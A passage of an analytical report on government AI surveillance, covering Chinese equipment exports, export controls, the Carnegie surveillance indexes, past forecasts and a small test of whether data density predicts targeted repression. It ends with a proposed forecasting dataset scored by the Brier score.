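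LIMS is much closer to targeting. Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) reports Amnesty's allegation that the authorities have monitored more than four million people, about 1.7% of the population. If the agencies had chosen those people at random, the network model of Radaelli and colleagues implies an 82% chance that someone with 100 contacts would be among them or have at least one contact who was. The agencies surely choose more deliberately, but their files would still contain at least a few messages from a very large number of people they had not chosen to monitor.

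Cameras don't contribute to these figures, and neither Lahore's high rank for camera density nor a count of its public cameras would reveal LIMS. A list of what phone companies must install to get a licence would have been much more informative.

### Why governments buy from China

American officials often describe the spread of Chinese surveillance technology as a Chinese state strategy. The state does subsidise its technology companies, and its Export-Import Bank lends to their customers. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes one $250 million loan that requires the borrower to buy Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE.

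Beraja and colleagues found no link between Chinese aid and sales of surveillance AI, though we might expect one if strategy were the main cause. Carter and Carter did find a link between aid and Huawei projects, but they took the projects from a database of Chinese development finance, which may make the link less surprising.

The two studies also disagree about regime type. Excluding Indonesia, the largest recipient, autocracies received nearly 70% of the money for Huawei projects. But when Carter and Carter adjusted for other factors such as population and income, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive the projects, and recent coup attempts made no difference. The studies most likely disagree because they cover different products. Almost any government wants a cheap phone network, but face recognition especially appeals to governments that fear their own citizens.

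In *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, Jili (2026) argues that Washington pays too little attention to what buyers want. His main example is Kenya, where the government adopted a Huawei safe-city system with a cheap Chinese loan after Al-Shabaab gunmen killed dozens of people at the Westgate shopping mall in 2013. The system was a quick and very visible way to show frightened voters that the state was acting, and it was easier than reforming the police. But the hurried loan arrangements weakened competition and public scrutiny. Jili also notes that governments can acquire these tools for acceptable reasons and still use them to monitor protests.

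Terrorism can't explain every purchase. Senegal and Zambia, Wakabi points out, spent heavily despite relatively low terrorist threats. Price probably explains some of the rest. Huawei's telecommunications equipment can cost up to 30% less than its competitors', and its projects go disproportionately to poorer countries.

These explanations are hard to separate, because a cheap loan can serve both Beijing's strategy and the buyer's needs. The evidence suggests that fear of unrest or crime often determines when a government buys, while price and credit have more influence on which company it chooses. The spread of Chinese equipment therefore partly reflects which governments needed loans.

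Buyers can also turn to suppliers from Israel, South Korea and the United States, according to Wakabi, although Chinese companies are the main suppliers and financiers. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in the African study, which is unsurprising because the study set out to map Chinese surveillance. Israeli companies may matter more than trade records suggest, because Beraja and colleagues rely on public announcements, and sales of spyware such as Pegasus, made by Israel's NSO Group, are usually secret. Jili argues that the West's own role in the spyware trade makes American warnings about China look hypocritical to many governments.

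### What export controls can reach

Export controls mainly restrict sales to surveillance companies, which matter less here than those companies' own sales abroad. Since 2019, the United States has restricted what companies can sell to Huawei, Hikvision and several other Chinese surveillance companies. This can make their products worse or more expensive, but it doesn't prohibit Hikvision from selling cameras to Zambia. American rules can apply to a sale between two foreign countries only if the product depends on American parts or technology that the rules cover.

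European law addresses the buyer more directly. Under rules from 2021, a company that knows a customer intends to use its cyber-surveillance products for internal repression must tell its government, which can then require an export licence. But the rules focus on products designed for covert surveillance, so they cover phone interception much better than street cameras.

Even where the rules clearly apply, it is hard to find out how governments enforce them. The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion, according to Amnesty's presentation. The Tribune's *Pakistan's mass surveillance, censorship backed by China, US, EU, UAE tech firms* reports that the German and Canadian export authorities acknowledged Amnesty's questions but didn't answer them. Amnesty also wrote to 20 companies, and only two replied in full.

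The controls had not closed these gaps by 2026. In April, Wakabi was still calling on exporting countries to impose stricter limits on sales and financing. Limits on financing may be more promising for Africa, since many of the projects depend on loans, but the most important lender is a Chinese state bank. Beraja and colleagues suggest treating surveillance AI like technology with both military and civilian uses, or like goods made with child labour. The second approach would let importing countries refuse software trained on data from repression.

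Sandvine's history shows that pressure on a supplier can work without stopping the buyer. In February 2024 the United States restricted exports to the company over its role in Egyptian censorship, and it lifted the restrictions that October after Sandvine promised to leave undemocratic markets. Pakistan's firewall now runs on Geedge's technology and some of Sandvine's old servers.

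## Country indexes and past forecasts of spread

Sales records leave out systems that governments build themselves or buy from domestic companies. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with indexes that cover almost every country. The best known comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington.

### How the Carnegie index works

For the first edition, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) worked with one full-time researcher and some volunteers to search public sources on 176 countries. They looked for documented evidence of smart-city or safe-city systems, facial recognition, and "smart policing", which includes software that predicts crime. They trusted major international newspapers and magazines most and national outlets next. They used blogs and other web articles only when several sources agreed.

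The second edition, Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, added a fourth category, the automated monitoring of social media.

| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
| Smart or safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | Not counted | 38 |

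The increase from 75 to 97 may come partly from the new category and partly from sources the researchers had missed the first time. A comparison in the 2019 edition has the same problem. Freedom House found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries in 2018, and a year later Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. He treats this as rapid spread, but two teams with different methods could get quite different totals even if nothing had changed.

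The index records only whether a country has the technology, so a country with one police trial counts the same as China. Feldstein designed it this way because he thought too little was known to rate how heavily each country used its systems. He also didn't try to separate lawful use from abuse. The index measures neither data density nor repression, so it can't show whether one leads to the other.

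A country's absence from the index means only that the researchers didn't find enough proof. In 2019 they left out Belarus and other countries because the evidence was anecdotal. A commercial firm's 2026 rating puts Belarus among the six most dangerous countries for state surveillance. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, also argues that AI cameras were far more widely available than the 2019 edition suggested.

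An index that records only whether a country has a system is also more likely to include large countries. Suppose that each city has a 2% chance of running a system that the press has reported. A country with ten cities then has an 18% chance of entering the index, and a country with 100 cities has an 87% chance, even though police in both countries are equally interested in the technology.

### Which countries adopted it

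Feldstein sorted countries by regime using the average of three democracy ratings on a ten-point scale. Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* gives the cut-offs, from below 2.5 for closed autocracies to 8 or more for liberal democracies. In 2019, 51% of liberal democracies had AI surveillance, compared with 41% of each of the two groups in between and 37% of closed autocracies. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that this surprised Feldstein, who had expected to find the technology mainly in the Gulf states and "countries in China's orbit".

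Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption. This isn't a finding about repression, because his index doesn't measure abuse. For the same reason, the index can't test his view that the quality of a country's government matters most for whether it abuses the technology. The trade study by Beraja and colleagues found that sales leaned towards weak democracies and autocracies, but only relative to those countries' purchases of other advanced goods.

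Military spending predicted adoption much better. Of the 50 countries that spent the most, 40 (80%) had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28%). Feldstein suggests that big spenders tend to have more money, more technical skill and more specific threats. But he ranked countries by total spending, which favors large economies, and these have more cities where a researcher could find AI surveillance.

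Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had AI surveillance in 2019, which he attributed to weak technological development. This suggests that income matters, though he did not test income directly.

Members of China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of foreign infrastructure projects, seem to have been about as likely as other countries to have AI surveillance. Feldstein saw considerable overlap because 36 of 86 members (42%) had it, but the share for the remaining 90 countries works out at 43%.

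The 2022 data offer some support for the forecast by Carrozza and colleagues that hybrid regimes would be the most eager customers. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, identified 67 "swing states", which are weak democracies or hybrid regimes. He found AI surveillance in 44 of them (66%), compared with 47% of all other countries. He chose the 67 using his own judgement as well as democracy scores, so the gap could depend partly on his choices.

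### Ratings that include abuse

The newest index that goes clearly further is Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, which uses data from 2024 to 2026. Recorded Future, a security company, rates 193 countries on what their surveillance agencies can do, whether they have misused it, and how well courts or other bodies oversee them. Its descriptions of the risk levels make it possible to sort the countries roughly by capability and abuse:

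| Surveillance capability | Regular political abuse | No such record | Share with abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or advanced | 31 | 58 | 35% |
| Less advanced or minimal | 55 | 49 | 53% |

Governments with cruder tools misuse them more often than the better-equipped governments in the top row, probably because many of the best-equipped countries are rich democracies. This suggests that capability alone is not enough to produce repression. The comparison is useful evidence because Recorded Future rated every country, including those where no misuse occurred.

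Recorded Future's ratings do not test data density. They are meant for business travellers, and they count spyware that agencies use against one person at a time as a capability. The analysts also combined capability, abuse and oversight when they assigned each level, so nobody can use the levels to show that oversight prevents abuse.

Feldstein (2025), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, gives countries graded yearly scores from 2005 to 2024, one for digital repression and another for the capacity to carry it out. In a later analysis, *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the average repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. They say that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor. It may be, but the index can't show this, because its repression score combines eight variables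 on website blocking, shutdowns, censorship, disinformation, arrests and the monitoring of social media, and none of them records whether a government used AI or cameras.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In December 2019 the press reported that the market research company IHS Markit had forecast a billion surveillance cameras worldwide by 2021. According to Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021*, this was an increase of nearly 30% from 770 million, with just over half of the cameras in China.

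The world has probably passed a billion surveillance cameras since then, as Comparitech's 2025 estimate for China alone was 700 million. Whether it did so by 2021 is harder to say, because nobody counts the cameras in use. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019) bases its totals on manufacturers' shipment records. To turn shipments into cameras in use, an analyst has to assume how long a camera lasts. If manufacturers shipped 150 million a year, there would be 1.05 billion cameras in use if each lasted seven years, but only 750 million if each lasted five.

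Even an accurate forecast of camera numbers would not have helped much in predicting repression. Security Today (2019) reports that in 2018 China had one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States had one for every 4.6. China's mass detentions in Xinjiang were already well under way by then.

The second forecast was that every Chinese citizen would have a single social credit score by 2020. The government had published a plan in 2014 to build a "social credit system" by 2020, and many foreign journalists and politicians took this to mean that one number would be used to decide what a person could do. In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence described it as an Orwellian system meant to control virtually every part of human life.

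China had no national score by the end of 2020 and has not introduced one since. Instead, it built blacklists, records on companies, and local pilot schemes, some of which gave residents points. The best-known blacklist stops people who ignore court judgments from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Enforcing it takes only a name, an ID number and a ticket office that checks the list. The forecasters were right that the government wanted to link records to penalties, but they assumed that a state with so much data would combine all of it into a judgement of each person.

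Many people also warned that Chinese exports would reproduce the Xinjiang model abroad. They rarely gave a date, so the warning is hard to score. The equipment did spread. Feldstein found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries in 2019, and by 2022 he put the number of countries using Chinese surveillance technology at more than 80. But he still described Xinjiang as "an extreme case", and *Rethinking Surveillance through a Democratic Governance Lens* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, calls China "unmatched" in the scale and sophistication of its surveillance.

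No foreign buyer is known to have detained hundreds of thousands of people after software flagged them. Myanmar comes closest in its methods, with checkpoints linked to a national database, but its military started with paper archives and a wanted list. So the warning correctly predicted that the products would spread, but the mass detentions have not followed so far. A weaker version of the warning has come true in several countries, where buyers use parts of the Chinese system against opponents.

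Two of Feldstein's own forecasts are easier to check. In 2019 he expected AI surveillance to grow in sub-Saharan Africa, and GIZ now calls the pace and breadth of adoption there exceptional. In June 2022 he warned that China's health codes could outlast the pandemic and serve new forms of political repression. That same month, officials in Zhengzhou abused the codes as he had warned, turning depositors' codes red. But China gave up most uses of the codes in December, so he was wrong about how long they would last.

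The forecasts about equipment were more accurate than those about how governments would use it. This is probably because camera sales follow prices and budgets fairly smoothly, while a decision to round people up can depend on a few officials.

### A worked test of "dense, therefore targeted"

The places in the earlier case studies can provide a small test of whether data density predicts where AI repression spreads. In the table, "targeted" means that the authorities used population-wide checks or records to single out protesters, opponents, suspected militants or members of an ethnic group. "Can vote them out" refers to whether residents can use elections to remove the authority that runs the surveillance. Unrest includes armed conflict, and counts if it occurred in the three years before targeting began or, in places without targeting, in the three years before the end of 2025.

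| Place | Dense before? | Can vote them out? | Recent unrest? | Targeted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hebron | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gaza | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moscow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhengzhou | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Occupied Ukraine | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Myanmar | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tehran | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda | No | No | Yes | Yes |
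| London | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mauritius | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The table leaves out Kabul because it isn't clear how the Taliban use their cameras, and it leaves out the United States because people disagree about whether its immigration searches belong in the last column. "No" in that column means there is no known case. That is better evidence that no cases exist in Seoul, where journalists can investigate the police, than it would be in Kabul.

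A hit is a place where the rule predicted targeting and targeting followed. A miss is a place where targeting followed although the rule didn't predict it, and a false alarm is a place where the rule predicted targeting but none followed.

| Predict targeting if... | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correctly predicted "no" | Right out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection is dense | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
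| Residents can't vote them out | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| There was recent unrest | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Dense, and recent unrest | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Dense, and residents can't vote them out | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| All three | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Always predict targeting | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Data density predicts targeting worse than a rule that predicts it everywhere. Adding density to the voting rule also makes that rule worse, because it excludes four places where the authorities carried out targeting with sparse records.

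### Why these scores are only illustrative

The density rule has no correct "no" predictions because the table has no place with sparse data and no targeting, and nobody writes investigations about such places. Adding 20 of them would make the rule right in 25 of 32 cases (78%), while adding 20 places with dense data and no targeting would make it right in only 5 of 32 (16%). The score therefore depends mostly on which places are missing, so 5 out of 12 is weak evidence against density.

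The codings are also debatable. Myanmar had thin records when the military seized power, but a large database by the time officers began checking travellers against it on highways. Iran installed its smart cameras after the protests, but it already had registers of citizens and vehicles. Counting both as dense would raise the rule's score to 7. But police in Xinjiang collected much of their data after deciding to target Uyghurs, and counting Xinjiang as sparse would lower the original score to 4.

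The first column uses different measures of density for different places. Gaza counts as dense because of its phones, Zhengzhou because of its health codes, and Mauritius because of its smart cameras. Uganda counts as sparse because it has few cameras, but a camera count doesn't measure its phone records.

The perfect score for voting deserves even more suspicion, because whoever fills in such a table already knows which governments are repressive. The table counts Hebron and Gaza as places without a vote because their residents can't vote in Israeli elections. If it used Israel's own democracy rating, the voting rule would miss both. The rule also can't explain differences within China, where nobody can vote the government out but only some regions have seen mass detention.

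Türkiye was not used to make the table, and adding it would probably end the perfect score. In March 2025 the arrest of Istanbul's mayor set off large protests, and Recorded Future reports that police used facial recognition to identify and detain protesters. The police reportedly invited bids for 13,000 more facial-recognition cameras the day after the arrest. Turkish elections are unfair in many ways, but the opposition can win them, as it had in Istanbul. The voting rule would therefore probably have missed this targeting, which the unrest rule would have predicted. One case doesn't make unrest the better predictor, and Türkiye came to attention for the same reason as most of the other cases.

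### A dataset that could settle the question

To avoid choosing cases by their outcomes, researchers could take every city with more than a million residents and observe it every year from 2010. A sample of countries would be easier to build, but Xinjiang and Hebron show how much can differ within one state's control. The researchers would need to record at least these variables:

| Variable | What to record |
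|---|---|
| Targeting | Date of the first documented case, who was targeted, and whether software identified known people or scored everyone |
| Identifiers | Share of adults with a national ID number, and share of phones registered to a named person |
| Collection | Cameras connected to recognition software, phone records the state can search, and how long it keeps them |
| Unrest | Number and size of protests in each quarter |
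| Legal and political limits | Elections, independent courts, privacy law, and who must approve a search |
| Capacity to act | Police and other security staff per 1,000 residents |
| Visibility | Press freedom and the presence of groups that document abuses |

Two people should code targeting independently, without seeing the density figures, so that a city's reputation for surveillance doesn't affect their decision.

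Some of these data already exist at country level. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) describes yearly ratings from 2000 to 2025 of arrests for political content, how comprehensively each government monitors political content on social media, and how far privacy law limits its access to personal data. Usually at least five experts rate each country, and a statistical model combines their answers and estimates the uncertainty. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against relying on estimates based on three or fewer experts, which are mostly for small countries. Privacy International has collected examples of facial recognition at protests, which could help measure the targeting variable.

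Collection density would be the hardest to measure. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) warns that procurement disclosures can be late and selective, and that they are better evidence of formal adoption than of daily use. Some of the most important kinds of data may also be too common to help predict where AI repression spreads. Recorded Future counts about 160 countries that require an ID card or passport to register a SIM card. If targeting depends on linking phones to names, most governments already meet that condition, so we can't use it to predict which of them will target people this way.

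Each forecast should use only what was known on 31 December of a given year and predict whether targeting will begin in the next two years. Researchers could fit their models on forecasts made up to 2018, test them on forecasts made from 2020 to 2023, and publish new forecasts before the outcomes are known. They should keep old versions of every source, because Mechkova and colleagues note that their estimates shift slightly with each release. They should also score the forecasts again several years later, because the public may learn of a system long after its first use, as it did with Lavender.

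The Brier score is a suitable way to score these forecasts. For each city, the researchers subtract the outcome (1 for targeting, 0 for none) from the forecast probability and square the result. They then average the squares across cities, and a lower average is better. Suppose that targeting begins in 5 of 100 cities. A forecaster who gives every city a 5% chance scores 0.0475. A second forecaster gives ten cities a 30% chance and the other 90 a 2.2% chance, and targeting begins in three of the ten and two of the 90. The second forecaster scores 0.0406, about 15% better, even though seven of the ten cities rated as higher risk had no targeting.

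The researchers would then compare two models on the same held-out years, one using unrest, elections, legal limits and police numbers, and the other adding collection density. If density improves the score, it provides information that the other variables lack. With only five cases of targeting per 100 cities, a single unexpected case could reverse the result, so they would need many hundreds of cities for a small difference between the models to mean much.
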